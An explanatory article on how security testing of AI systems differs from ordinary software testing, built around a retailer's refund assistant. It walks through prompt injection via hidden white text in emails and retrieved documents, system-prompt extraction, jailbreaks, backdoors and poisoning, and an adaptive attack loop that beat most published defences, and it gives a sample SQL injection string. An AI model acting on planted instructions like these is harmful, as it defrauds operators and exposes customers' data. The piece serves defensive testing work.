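# Security testing of AI systems compared with traditional software testing, and why organisations have been slow to adapt

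## What security testing covers in ordinary software and in AI systems

Security testing means probing a computer system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses before an attacker can use them. The practice is decades old in ordinary software. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) dates the first computer-security "red teams" to the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency used them to assess classified systems.

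AI systems are a newer target for security testing. A model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. An AI system is a model together with the software, data, instructions, tools and permissions around it. Much recent work concerns large language models, which take in and produce text, and which companies now connect to mailboxes, databases and payment systems.

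Much of what surrounds a model is ordinary software, and ordinary tests still apply to it, but the model itself needs different tests. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes reference guides on both. Its minimum standard for software developers (NIST, 2021) lists machine-learning code among the kinds of software that need specialised tests, but does not cover those tests.

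### The usual methods for ordinary software

Static analysis examines source code without running it. The scanner flags patterns that often indicate a security problem, such as a call to an unsafe function or a password written into the code. Developers can use a scanner as soon as they have written a few lines.

Dynamic testing runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected results. It raises few false alarms, but nobody can try every input to a sizeable program, so the choice of inputs matters a lot. NIST gives the example of a program that stores up to 100 items in one way and larger numbers in another. Tests with 99, 100 and 101 items would be useful, but only someone who knows the code would think of them. For software that offers a web service, a web application scanner automates part of this testing by probing the live pages for vulnerabilities.

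A fuzzer generates enormous numbers of test inputs, largely without selecting them. Many are malformed, for example very long, empty, or full of special characters. Only a tiny fraction trigger a problem, and the fuzzer usually detects only gross misbehaviour such as a crash, but it needs very little supervision.

A penetration test is a time-limited, authorised attack on a named system that produces a list of findings to fix. *CHECK penetration testing*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it to a health check that catches high blood pressure before it does any harm. Testers mostly look for combinations of weaknesses that give more access than any single one would. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008) lists the method's limits: it takes a lot of skilled labour, it can crash the system under test, and testers have to work to a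 deadline that attackers don't have.

Red teaming has a wider scope because it imitates a realistic adversary attacking a whole organisation. Members of a red team may send fake emails to staff or try to get past the front desk, and they also test whether the defenders detect them. Majumdar and colleagues trace the colour to Prussian war games of the early nineteenth century, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. In AI, the term often means any adversarial probing of a model, though specialists dispute this usage.

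### One ordinary flaw, from discovery to retest

Suppose a retailer's website has a page for tracking orders. When a customer types an order number, the page's code inserts it into a query written in SQL, the standard language for database requests, and displays the matching order. During a penetration test, a tester types a single quotation mark instead of a number and gets a database error, which strongly suggests that the database is treating typed text as part of the command. She then enters `1047' OR '1'='1`. The database now searches for orders whose number is 1047 or for which 1 equals 1. Since 1 always equals 1, every order matches, and the page lists them all, including names and addresses. This flaw is called SQL injection and has been around for decades.

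The tester writes up the flaw with a severity score, usually from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a public formula that turns answers to a fixed set of questions into a number from 0 to 10. The questions cover whether an attacker can reach the flaw over the internet, whether the attack needs an account, unusual conditions or a victim who clicks on something, and how badly it damages the secrecy, correctness or availability of the data. This flaw is open to anyone online, needs no account or help from a victim, and exposes all the data without altering any. It scores 7.5 under version 3.1, in the "high" band. The score measures only severity, whereas testers who call a finding high-risk are also judging how likely somebody is to exploit it.

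The developers write a patch of a few lines that changes the query so that the database receives the command and the customer's text separately, and treats the text only as an order number to look up. The tester sends the same string again, the page shows that no such order exists, and she records the finding as fixed. The share of findings that are fixed is called the resolution rate. The developers keep the string as a regression test, which they run on every new version to check that the bug has not returned.

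### The parts of an AI system

Now suppose the same retailer installs a customer-service assistant that reads emails, looks up orders and issues refunds. The assistant is built around a large language model, probably one that another company trained and rents out. When an email arrives, the surrounding code assembles one long text. It starts with the operator's instructions, or system prompt, which might tell the assistant to be polite and to approve claims under £50. The code then adds the email and any passages it has found by searching the retailer's own documents, such as the returns policy. Engineers call this technique of searching for passages and giving them to the model retrieval-augmented generation.

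The model uses this text to produce either a reply or a request to use a tool, for instance to look up order 1047. The code carries out any such request, adds the result to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the case is closed. An AI system that takes actions through tools is called an agent. This agent's permissions limit which orders it can read and how much it can refund before a person has to approve.

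### What an attacker can attempt at each part

The easiest way to attack the system is through the mailbox, because anyone can send an email. Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. Here, an attacker might add a line of white text under a complaint about a broken kettle, claiming that a supervisor has already approved a refund of £400. The model receives the operator's instructions and the complaint in a single stream. If it treats the white text as an instruction, it requests the refund, and the code issues it.

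NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) compares this weakness to SQL injection, because data and commands share a channel in both cases. The retailer fixed its tracking page by separating data from commands. Language models have no equally clean fix, and NIST judged in 2025 that the available defences did not give full protection.

NIST calls an injection direct when it comes from the system's main user, and indirect when a third party plants it in something the model will later read. A customer's injection against the email assistant is hard to classify, because the customer is both the person the assistant serves and a stranger whose text the retailer has no reason to trust. Injection through retrieved documents is more clearly indirect. If the retailer's document store includes product reviews, anyone who can post a review can put text in front of the model. NIST cites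 research in which a single crafted document in such a store was enough to steer a system's answers. Attackers can hide the planted text in parts of a page that people don't see, or encode it and have the model decode it.

Attackers may want to steal the operator's instructions as well as override them. A fraudster who knows about the £50 rule will claim £49 to stay under the limit. Researchers cited by NIST used a small set of fixed requests, such as asking the model to repeat every sentence of the conversation, and recovered more than 60% of the hidden prompts for some combinations of model and data set.

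Other attacks go for the model itself:

- An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered so that a model misclassifies it or misbehaves. The best-known cases come from image recognition, where small changes to a stop sign have made a model classify it as a speed limit sign. If the refund assistant judged photographs of damaged goods, a doctored photograph could do the same job.
- A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past the restrictions on its output, for instance through role-play or a translation into a less common language.
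- Model theft, or model extraction, means working out a model's internal details from its answers to many queries. One team did this to commercial language models and recovered the size of an internal layer and part of the weights, which is well short of a working copy.

In data poisoning, an attacker alters training or reference data so that the model misbehaves later. Publishers of large data sets often distribute only a list of web addresses, so an attacker can buy a lapsed domain on the list and change what future developers download from it. The altered data may create a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. A malicious supplier can also provide a model that already contains a backdoor, and NIST cites work in which backdoors survived both later fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) and safety training. The retailer might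 fine-tune its model on old customer emails, and a fraudster could in principle have planted harmful material in them beforehand.

In a data extraction attack, the attacker obtains private information from the model's training data or from the text the model is processing. NIST reports that some models output items such as email addresses at rates above 8%, though they sometimes linked the information to the wrong person.

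The harm a prompt injection can do depends on the system's tools and permissions. An injected chatbot without tools can only produce bad text. An injected email assistant might forward customers' messages to an outside mailbox or, in a scenario NIST describes, send the malicious email to everyone in the contact list, so that the attack spreads like a worm. NIST therefore suggests that designers assume the model will at some point produce malicious output, and limit what that output can do. A tester would then also attack the £50 refund limit itself, to check whether the payment code enforces it or it appears only in the model's instructions.

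The code around the model can still have the same flaws as ordinary software. If a programmer lets the model write the order number straight into a database query, the SQL injection described for the tracking page becomes possible by email. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that attackers target the weakest part of a system, whether or not it is AI, so a red team that attacks only the AI or only the other software is not imitating a real adversary. The argument is hard to fault for a system like the refund assistant, in which a model's mistake costs money only once ordinary code has acted on it.

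### What counts as a failure

Security specialists traditionally sort harm into losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and all three apply to AI systems. An email containing injected instructions could make a retailer's refund assistant disclose another customer's order, pay a false claim, or get stuck in a loop while other customers wait. NIST adds a fourth category for generative AI, misuse, in which an attacker gets around the owner's restrictions to obtain something harmful from the model. Most retailers would want to know if someone persuaded their refund assistant to write malware, even though this takes nothing from their customers.

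| Kind of system | Part probed | How testers probe it | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software | Source code | Static analysis, manual review | An unsafe pattern, such as a password in the code |
| Ordinary software | Running program | Chosen test cases, web application scanning | A wrong output, or data on show that should be private |
| Ordinary software | Input handling | Fuzzing | A crash or similar breakdown |
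| Ordinary software | A named system or network | Penetration test | Testers gain access they should not have |
| Ordinary software | The whole organisation | Red teaming | The team reaches its objective, or the defenders miss it |
| AI system | Model | Jailbreaks, adversarial examples, large numbers of queries | Forbidden output, a misread input, or leaked details of the model |
| AI system | Training data | Checks on the data's origin, searches for triggers, prompts for memorised text | A planted behaviour, or a private record in the output |
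| AI system | Operator's instructions | Requests to ignore or repeat them | The assistant breaks a rule or discloses the text |
| AI system | Emails and retrieved documents | Planted instructions, visible or hidden | The assistant acts on the planted text |
| AI system | Tools and permissions | Injections aimed at a particular action | An unauthorised refund, or another customer's data sent out |
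| AI system | Surrounding code | All the software methods, plus hostile model output | Any of the software failures above |

For the AI rows, a single attempt often shows little, so testers make many and report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach their stated goal. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, warn that this rate describes one session and may change on a second run. They also advise against comparing different applications on the rate alone, because it depends on whether the attacks suit the application, for example whether a banking chatbot was tested with attacks about banking.

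### Two meanings of "AI penetration testing"

"AI penetration testing" can mean testing an AI system, as when a tester sends hostile emails to the refund assistant, or using AI to test ordinary software, as when a tester sets an AI tool to find the SQL injection on the tracking page. Majumdar and colleagues keep the two apart, listing "AI-enhanced red teaming" among the methods of cyber security and treating the red teaming of AI under its own heading. Srivastava and colleagues use one name for both in their review, which begins with AI as a way to automate attack exercises against organisations and then turns to how well AI applications resist jailbreaks. The confusion is understandable because, as Sinha and colleagues observe, AI is changing both the systems that need securing and the testers' tools.

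The two activities differ in their target. Some testers use one model to write attacks, a second as the target and a third to judge the results, and this is still a test of an AI system because the target is a model. From here on, "AI security testing" means testing the security of AI systems, whatever tools the testers use.

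## Why the assumptions of software testing fail for AI models

The tester who found the SQL injection on the retailer's order-tracking page could rely on five assumptions. She knew what the page should show. She expected the same string to have the same effect each time she sent it. The developers could tell her how much of the page's code their tests had run. The database could keep commands separate from customers' text. Once she reported the flaw, the developers could find and change the faulty lines.

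The usual testing methods rely on these assumptions, which hold well enough in ordinary software. *Why the pentesting playbook doesn't fit*, by a penetration-testing manager at the security firm NVISO, lists four similar assumptions and argues that AI systems break most of them because of their design, not because of bugs. The assumptions fail to different degrees, though, and each is still partly useful.

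### A specification says what is correct

A test needs a test oracle, meaning a rule, program or person that decides whether an output is correct. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, covers 694 publications going back to 1978, when the term first appeared. The best oracle is a formal specification. If a function should square its input, a program can check every output against that rule. Without a specification, testers can compare the output with an earlier version's. Some oracles take no effort to write. For example, no program should crash, whatever its purpose, which is why a fuzzer needs so little supervision. If no other oracle is available, a person has to judge the output.

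In practice, a person often has to judge whether a program's output is correct. Barr and colleagues observe that most testers in industry have no formal specification to check against, and they were describing the years before large language models. Language models make this difficulty, known as the oracle problem, worse. A complaint about a broken kettle has no single correct reply, and *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) points out that exact-match checks are less effective when many answers are acceptable. Testers also can't rely on crashes or malformed output to reveal a failure, because a model that discloses another customer's address returns well-formed text, just as it does when it works correctly.

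Terragni (2026) adds in *From Untestable to Testable* that developers who build on somebody else's trained model usually have no labelled examples to test it with, because they didn't need any for training. When developers trained their own models, they assembled a large set of labelled examples and could hold some back for testing. Hiring people to label new examples is expensive, and the labellers may disagree about what counts as correct.

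Security testers have a somewhat easier job than testers of general quality, because many security failures are actions. A script can check the payment record to see whether the £400 refund went out. It is harder to decide whether a reply revealed the gist of the operator's instructions, or whether a jailbroken answer contained anything harmful. Testers often use a second model to judge such cases. *AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026), an open-source framework for testing the security of AI systems, includes a judge of this kind, which was correct in 92% of cases about whether a jailbreak had worked.

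An automated judge that is right 92% of the time can still mislead when successful attacks are rare. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 attacks succeed and the judge is wrong 8% of the time on both successes and failures. It will flag about 9 of the 10 successes and miss the other, and it will also flag about 79 of the 990 failures. Somebody then has to read about 88 transcripts to find the 9 real successes.

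Terragni favours metamorphic testing, which three researchers proposed in 1998 for programs whose correct output nobody knows. The tester changes the input in a way that should have a predictable effect and checks for that effect. For example, negating a number should leave its square unchanged. With the refund assistant, rewording a complaint shouldn't change the refund, and neither should adding a line of white text at the bottom. Testers can use one such relation to check any number of automatically generated pairs of inputs.

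Terragni's group gathered 191 such relations from 1,024 papers, implemented 36 of them, and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. On average 18% of the tests failed, rising to 80% for the worst relation. The group then examined 937 failures by hand and judged about 62% to be real. The rest were false alarms, for example because a paraphrase had changed the meaning or because two different answers were both acceptable. If that sample was typical, about 11% of all the tests exposed a genuine fault. These models are now old, so their failure rates are a poor guide to those of current models. But the false alarms come mostly from the ambiguity of language, which newer models don't remove.

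### The same input gives the same output

Retesting a patched program with the original string makes sense only if that string would have worked again without the patch, which it usually would. Software can behave randomly, for instance when the result depends on which of two processes finishes first, and such bugs are hard to reproduce. But programmers generally treat this variation as a defect and try to remove it.

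A language model's replies to the same input normally vary. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software around it picks one at random according to those probabilities. The new token is added to the text and the process repeats. One different choice near the start can change the rest of the reply, so an email containing injected instructions may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* (2025) argues that traditional testing relies on deterministic oracles, which are poorly suited to probabilistic systems. Lempinen and colleagues conclude that running a security test once isn't enough, and their framework lets the user choose how many times to repeat it.

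Repeating an attack makes a tester more likely to discover that it can work. Suppose a malicious email gets the assistant to issue a refund on 1% of tries. A tester who sends it once will miss the problem 99% of the time. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all n tries fail is (1−p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1−(1−p)^n.

| Number of tries | Chance of at least one success if p = 1% | Chance of at least one success if p = 0.1% |
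|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% |

A tester needs about 300 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing an attack that works 1% of the time. An attacker needs only one success and can send 1,000 emails for almost nothing, and the chance that all of them fail is about 1 in 23,000.

Now suppose the tester sends the email 300 times and the attack never succeeds. Its success rate could still be above zero, but it is unlikely to be above 1%, because an attack with a 1% success rate would fail 300 times in a row only about 5% of the time. Under what statisticians call the rule of three, an attack that fails in all n independent trials has a success rate below about 3/n at 95% confidence. This approximation comes from setting (1−p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p, the success rate. After 1,000 tests without a success,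 the upper limit falls to about 0.3%.

These bounds are weaker than they look, since a success rate of 0.3% would still give an attacker with 1,000 tries a 95% chance of getting in. Keeping that chance below 5% would require a rate under about 0.005%, and showing that by testing alone would take about 58,000 tests with no successful attack. How many tests are worth running depends on what a successful attack would cost the retailer.

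The formula also assumes that the tries are independent, which they may not be. Many models have a "temperature" setting that controls randomness, and at temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token. Sending the same email 300 times at that setting may reveal no more than sending it once. NVISO recommends temperature zero or a fixed random seed for regression runs because this makes failures easier to reproduce, but warns that someone can still manipulate the model. A retailer that tests at temperature zero and deploys at a higher setting also hasn't tested the system its customers use.

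A bigger limitation is that the rule of three applies only to inputs like those in the sample. Suppose a tester draws 300 emails at random from a collection of 10,000 known injections, and exactly one email in the collection works, but works every time. The average success rate is 0.01%, and the tester has a 3% chance of drawing the dangerous email. An attacker who has found that email can send it and succeed on the first try. If he writes something unlike anything in the collection, the 300 clean tests put no bound on his chance of success. He can also revise the wording after each refusal, which random sampling doesn't test. A published attack success rate has the same limitation, since it describes only the attacks that somebody chose to run.

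NVISO describes a team whose chatbot had one rule, never to reveal its system prompt. The team tested it against known jailbreaks, and the results looked fine. Two days after launch, a user extracted the prompt with a variation that the test suite hadn't included. NVISO doesn't name the team, so the story is weak evidence, but it illustrates how a chatbot can pass a sound test against known jailbreaks and still be vulnerable to variations on them.

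Random sampling can miss rare failures in ordinary software too. If a bug appears only when a 32-bit input equals one particular value, a random test has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of triggering it. But software testers can read the code, find the line that checks for that value, and write a test that reaches it.

### Testers can measure coverage

Code coverage is the share of a program's statements, or of the branches between them, that a set of tests has run. It shows testers which code they haven't tested, but high coverage doesn't prove that a program is correct, and some researchers doubt that it even predicts how many bugs a test suite will find. Testers can also read the code to learn which inputs it handles the same way. In NIST's example of the program that changes its storage method above 100 items, 5 items and 50 take the same path, so testers can learn a good deal about one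 by testing the other.

Measuring how much code a test runs reveals almost nothing about how thoroughly it tests a neural network, the kind of model behind most modern AI. The network's code performs the same multiplications and additions on every input, and its ability to tell a stop sign from a speed limit sign comes from learned numbers called weights. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) found that in most of the systems it tested, a single randomly chosen input ran 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons, the small computing units that make up the network.

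They therefore proposed neuron coverage, which is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold, chosen by the tester, for at least one test input. Coverage depends heavily on that threshold. In a toy example from a later paper, a network with six neurons has 67% coverage (4/6) at a threshold of 0 and 17% (1/6) at a threshold of 0.75.

DeepXplore, the tool that Pei and colleagues built around this measure, also offers a way around the oracle problem. It starts with several models trained for the same task and an image for which they give the same output. It then adjusts the image step by step, using the models' gradients (which show how each small change to the input would alter the output), until one model's output differs from the others' and new neurons have become active. If three driving models steer left and a fourth steers right, at least one is probably wrong, so the tool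 can find likely errors without anyone labelling the image. It found thousands of errors in 15 models. In one case, an Nvidia driving model correctly steered left when given a photograph of a road, but steered right, into the guardrail, when given a slightly darker copy.

In the driving example, the model treated two inputs in opposite ways even though any person would group them together, and the tester could not have learned from any line of code that they belonged apart. Making a model perfectly repeatable would not solve this problem, because randomness did not cause it.

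DeepXplore's inputs reached about 34% higher neuron coverage on average than the same number of random ones, but higher coverage does not necessarily make tests better. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) examined the link in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* by modifying two standard attack algorithms to activate more neurons as well. They generated 2,095 test suites for eight models, mostly image classifiers. Only 2 of 64 experimental results showed a strong positive link between coverage and the number of successful attacks, while 33 showed a negative one. Raising coverage also tended to make the images less natural and to bias the models' answers towards particular classes. Harel-Canada and colleagues do not call the measure useless, but they warn against making it the goal when generating tests.

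A replication, *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), had similar results. Tests designed to increase coverage found fewer defects than tests that followed the gradient towards a wrong answer. Testers who want to make a model fail therefore seem better off searching for wrong answers directly.

Those studies used fairly small networks, and language models add a problem of scale. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, needed 5.2 terabytes to store the internal states for 8,000 queries, and ruled out several coverage measures because computing them would require a pass through all the training data. The measures they could compute gave more encouraging results. They tested four open models, starting with 1,500 ordinary queries to each. In the attention layers, which relate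 words to one another, adding 500 paraphrases of those queries raised neuron coverage by an average of 3%, while adding 500 jailbreaks raised it by 15%. They also used the models' internal activity to build a detector that distinguished jailbreaks from normal queries with about 94% accuracy.

This result doesn't show whether coverage rose because the jailbreaks were attacks or because they were unfamiliar. Paraphrases are near-copies, so almost anything else would add more coverage than they did. Harmful questions without the jailbreak wording raised coverage by only about 6%, which suggests that the strange wording may account for much of the rest. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly on five language models by comparing inputs that caused errors with inputs containing harmless noise. The inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than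 the noisy ones, so nearly all the extra coverage came from novelty.

Coverage did track the variety of a test suite fairly well. It reflected how widely the samples were spread in 26 of 33 configurations, and how evenly they covered the categories in 30 of 33. Using coverage to guide the creation of new tests produced only slightly more successful attacks (4.56% more according to the paper's abstract, 3.35% according to its introduction). Ren and colleagues call coverage largely a placebo for finding errors, and their comparison with noise is the best reason to agree. A tester might still use it to remove near-duplicates, as Zhou and colleagues suggest, if that doesn't take too much computation.

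Testers of AI systems can also count the kinds of attack, languages, tools and entry points for outside text that they have tested. NVISO suggests checking this list against MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI. Such a count can show whether testers missed an entry point, such as the document store, but no current measure can show how much of the model's possible behaviour the tests have reached.

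### Instructions stay apart from data

NIST compares prompt injection to SQL injection because commands and data share a channel in both. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the centre published in December 2025. He and NIST largely agree on the facts, since both hold that the available defences are incomplete, but he worries that experienced web developers will hear "injection" and expect the kind of remedy they already know.

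The retailer's developers wrote what is called a parameterised query, which prevents SQL injection whatever the customer's text contains. Other old flaws have similar fixes. In a buffer overflow, an attacker supplies more data than a program has made room for, and the excess can end up running as code. To guard against this, some ARM processors can now tag regions of memory by purpose and enforce the separation in hardware. These fixes address the cause of the flaws because executing an instruction and storing a value are different operations inside a database or a processor.

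A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, so the operator's instructions and the white text in a customer's email are both just text that affects the prediction. Developers can try to detect injections, train the model to prioritise its operator's instructions, or mark which parts of the text are data. In David C's view, all three try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. They can make attacks harder. He is wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He concludes from how current models work that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is.

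Without an equivalent of parameterised queries, testers of AI models lose a way to verify security as well as a fix. Parameterised queries work for every possible input, so a tester with access to the code can rule out SQL injection by checking that all database requests use them, without trying any malicious inputs. Reading the refund assistant's prompt can't give her the same assurance, so she has to test a sample of inputs, which can't rule out attacks she didn't try.

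Designers can regain some of the assurance by putting the separation outside the model. David C suggests thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", the traditional name for a trusted program that someone with fewer rights tricks into using its powers on their behalf. Designers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so he advises limiting what it can do, as NIST does. He quotes with approval a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, while the refund assistant reads a customer's email, it could look up that customer's order and submit a claim, but it couldn't approve the claim.

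Ordinary code would enforce this restriction, so ordinary tests apply to it. A tester can leave out the model and send the payment system the worst requests a hijacked model could make, such as a £400 refund or another customer's order. The tester knows that the system should refuse every one, and can measure how much of the enforcing code the requests have run. The restriction makes the assistant less useful, since the retailer presumably installed it so that staff wouldn't have to approve refunds. If a business can't accept the risk that remains, David C says, a language model may be the wrong tool.

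He also points out that SQL injection, an easier problem, took a long time to address. Researchers described it in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, when many websites already used databases and few of their owners had dealt with the risk. It took a decade of breaches to bring better defaults. Organisations are now connecting language models to most kinds of application, and this time no complete fix is available.

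### Developers can locate a flaw and patch it

When ordinary software fails a test, developers can usually trace the failure to a particular place in the code. Sinha and colleagues note that common vulnerabilities tend to come from isolated mistakes, such as a forgotten check on an input, and that developers can often fix them with small changes. The tracking page needed a few new lines of code, and one retest with the original string was good evidence that they worked.

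The retailer can reword the operator's instructions to the refund assistant, filter its inputs or outputs, or tighten its permissions. But as Terragni explains, the cause may lie in the model itself, spread over billions of parameters that somebody else trained on data the retailer has never seen. Fixing it would then require further training, which the retailer may be unable to do. A retest is also less informative than it is for traditional software, because if the white-text email fails after the change, the retailer learns only that this wording failed on this occasion.

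Further training doesn't reliably fix whole groups of failures either. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* reports that retraining image models on failures found by following gradients didn't repair those found by aiming at coverage. A developer who retrains a model against known attacks therefore can't assume that it will resist attacks constructed differently. Researchers have studied adversarial examples for over a decade, but Sinha and colleagues judge that they have made little progress in getting image classifiers to withstand these altered inputs.

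Sinha and colleagues, who think the two kinds of red team should merge, give good reasons for caution about treating AI flaws as different in kind from software flaws. Software has unpatchable flaws too. Spectre is a family of weaknesses in modern processors, which save time by predicting what a program will do next and starting that work early. This leaves traces from which an attacker can work out secret data, and nobody can remove the problem in general without giving up much of the speed. The Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which networks use to exchange information about where to send internet traffic, is insecure by design and too widely used to replace. The industry manages both problems by blocking known attacks, making new ones harder to carry out and adding further layers of defence. David C recommends much the same approach to prompt injection.

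Traditional software can also be hard to read. A company that buys a program without its source code, or inherits one that nobody documented, has to judge it by its inputs and outputs.

The difference is partly one of degree, but it matters because unpatchable flaws are rare enough in software that specialists know the main ones by name, whereas many of the best-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. The supplier of a closed program can also read and correct its source code, while the supplier of a model has all the weights but mostly can't tell which of them made it follow an instruction in white text. However, Sinha and colleagues think AI has an advantage because it is newer. The internet can't easily drop BGP, but most AI systems don't yet depend on an insecure design that is too entrenched to change.

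Sinha and colleagues also suggest that testers report unpatchable AI flaws at two levels, as software security does with its public catalogues. The Common Weakness Enumeration lists types of weakness, such as SQL injection, while Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures lists individual flaws in particular products, such as a hole in a specific shopping program. For the retailer, "an email can make the assistant request an unauthorised refund" would stay open as a standing risk. "The payment system paid £400 without approval" would be a separate finding, which the developers can close by enforcing the £50 limit in code. If a report lists only the second finding and marks it fixed, it will show a high resolution rate even though the model is as easy to mislead as before.

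## What controlled experiments show about testing AI systems

A static test set is a fixed list of attacks that testers run against every system. Real attackers reword whatever fails, so such a list should make AI systems look safer than they are. Researchers have measured the size of this effect and have also compared single attempts with repeated ones, and human attackers with automated ones.

### Static and adaptive attacks

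Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but researchers generally test with static test sets or off-the-shelf attack programs not adjusted to the defence. The team, which included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used adaptive attacks, which they revised in response to each defence. These attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

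Their automated attacks run in a loop. The program writes an injection, tries it on the defended system, scores the result, and uses the best attempts so far to write the next ones. In the version they used against agents, one language model rewrites the injection and a second rates each attempt from 1 to 10, which separates attempts that nearly worked from those that came nowhere close.

Nasr and colleagues ran this search in AgentDojo, a public test environment from ETH Zurich. Each AgentDojo scenario gives an agent simulated tools, such as email, and an ordinary task from its user. The data the agent reads contains an injected instruction to do something else, and the attack succeeds if the agent does it. They tried AgentDojo's standard attack, which is a single template, on 80 scenarios, and then let the search try up to 800 injections per scenario. The table gives the results for two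 of their four models, along with the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed under each defence.

| Defence | How it works | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive | Ordinary tasks completed (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Marks the outside text to set it apart from instructions | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
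| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | Separate filter model | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | Separate filter model | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | Separate filter model | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | Google's commercial filter | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

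The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, but the search hijacked the undefended model in 75% of scenarios. A tester who relied on the static attack would have rated the undefended model as perfectly secure and could not have told whether any of the defences helped.

Spotlighting cut the success rate of adaptive attacks on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, and PIGuard cut it to 49%, though Nasr and colleagues believe that an attacker with a larger budget could still reach a high rate. PIGuard was the strongest defence for Gemini, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks Gemini completed from 74% to 39%. Any filter can lower the attack rate by blocking more text, including legitimate text, so an attack success rate means little unless the tester also reports how much useful work the system still does.

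Part of the gap between the static and adaptive columns may come from the number of attempts, since the standard attack relied on one template while the search could try 800 injections. Revising the attack also seems to have mattered. Against a defence called Data Sentinel, the automated attacker did badly at first, then found a few examples that partly worked and improved sharply by refining them. When Nasr and colleagues gave their search details of how MELON worked, its success rate on Llama 3.3 70B rose from 76% to 95%.

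When the search attacked a filter, it also had access to the filter's confidence score after each try, which outsiders may lack. Security researchers usually accept assumptions this generous to the attacker, because a defence that works only while its design stays secret may not work for long.

Nasr and colleagues didn't run the search against defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any outside text, because in most of these scenarios the attack could not have succeeded. This fits David C's advice to put the separation between instructions and data outside the model. Such designs suit only some tasks, though. An assistant that must read a customer's email before deciding what to do can't fix its whole plan in advance.

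### New attacks and repeated attempts

An earlier government experiment better separated the effect of new wording from the effect of repeated attempts. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), first appeared in January 2025. CAISI staff tested an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version), then among the models most resistant to hijacking in AgentDojo. AgentDojo's strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time.

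The staff then worked with red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute to write new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the user tasks in AgentDojo's simulated workplace and tested them on the rest. The strongest new attack worked 81% of the time on these held-back tasks, so its success was not limited to the tasks used to develop it. The attacks also succeeded in AgentDojo's three other environments (travel, banking and the chat program Slack), so an attacker may not need to know much about the system he is attacking.

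Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now several generations old, so neither figure describes current products. The comparison is still informative about testing because both figures come from the same model in the same kind of simulated office. A company that chose the model because of the 11% figure would have underestimated its weakness by a factor of seven.

To measure the effect of repetition separately, CAISI tried the attack for each of five malicious tasks 25 times instead of once. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If each try had had an independent 57% chance of success, 25 tries would almost certainly have succeeded on every task. The average reached only 80% because some attacks worked on most tries, while others rarely worked however often the testers repeated them. The average doesn't show which tasks have high success rates, so testers need to repeat attacks and report the results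 for each task.

### Human attackers and automated ones

Nasr and colleagues also held an online contest in which more than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes by attacking some of the same systems by hand. Entrants could watch the agent's actions as it responded, then revise their text and try again. At least one entrant succeeded at each challenge.

In 29 scenarios, the contestants and the automated search attacked the same combination of model and defence. In each one, at least one contestant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them within its 800 tries. But this compares a crowd, often of several hundred people, with a single run of the search. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Nasr and colleagues think several independent runs would have improved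 the search's result, since its success varied a lot from run to run.

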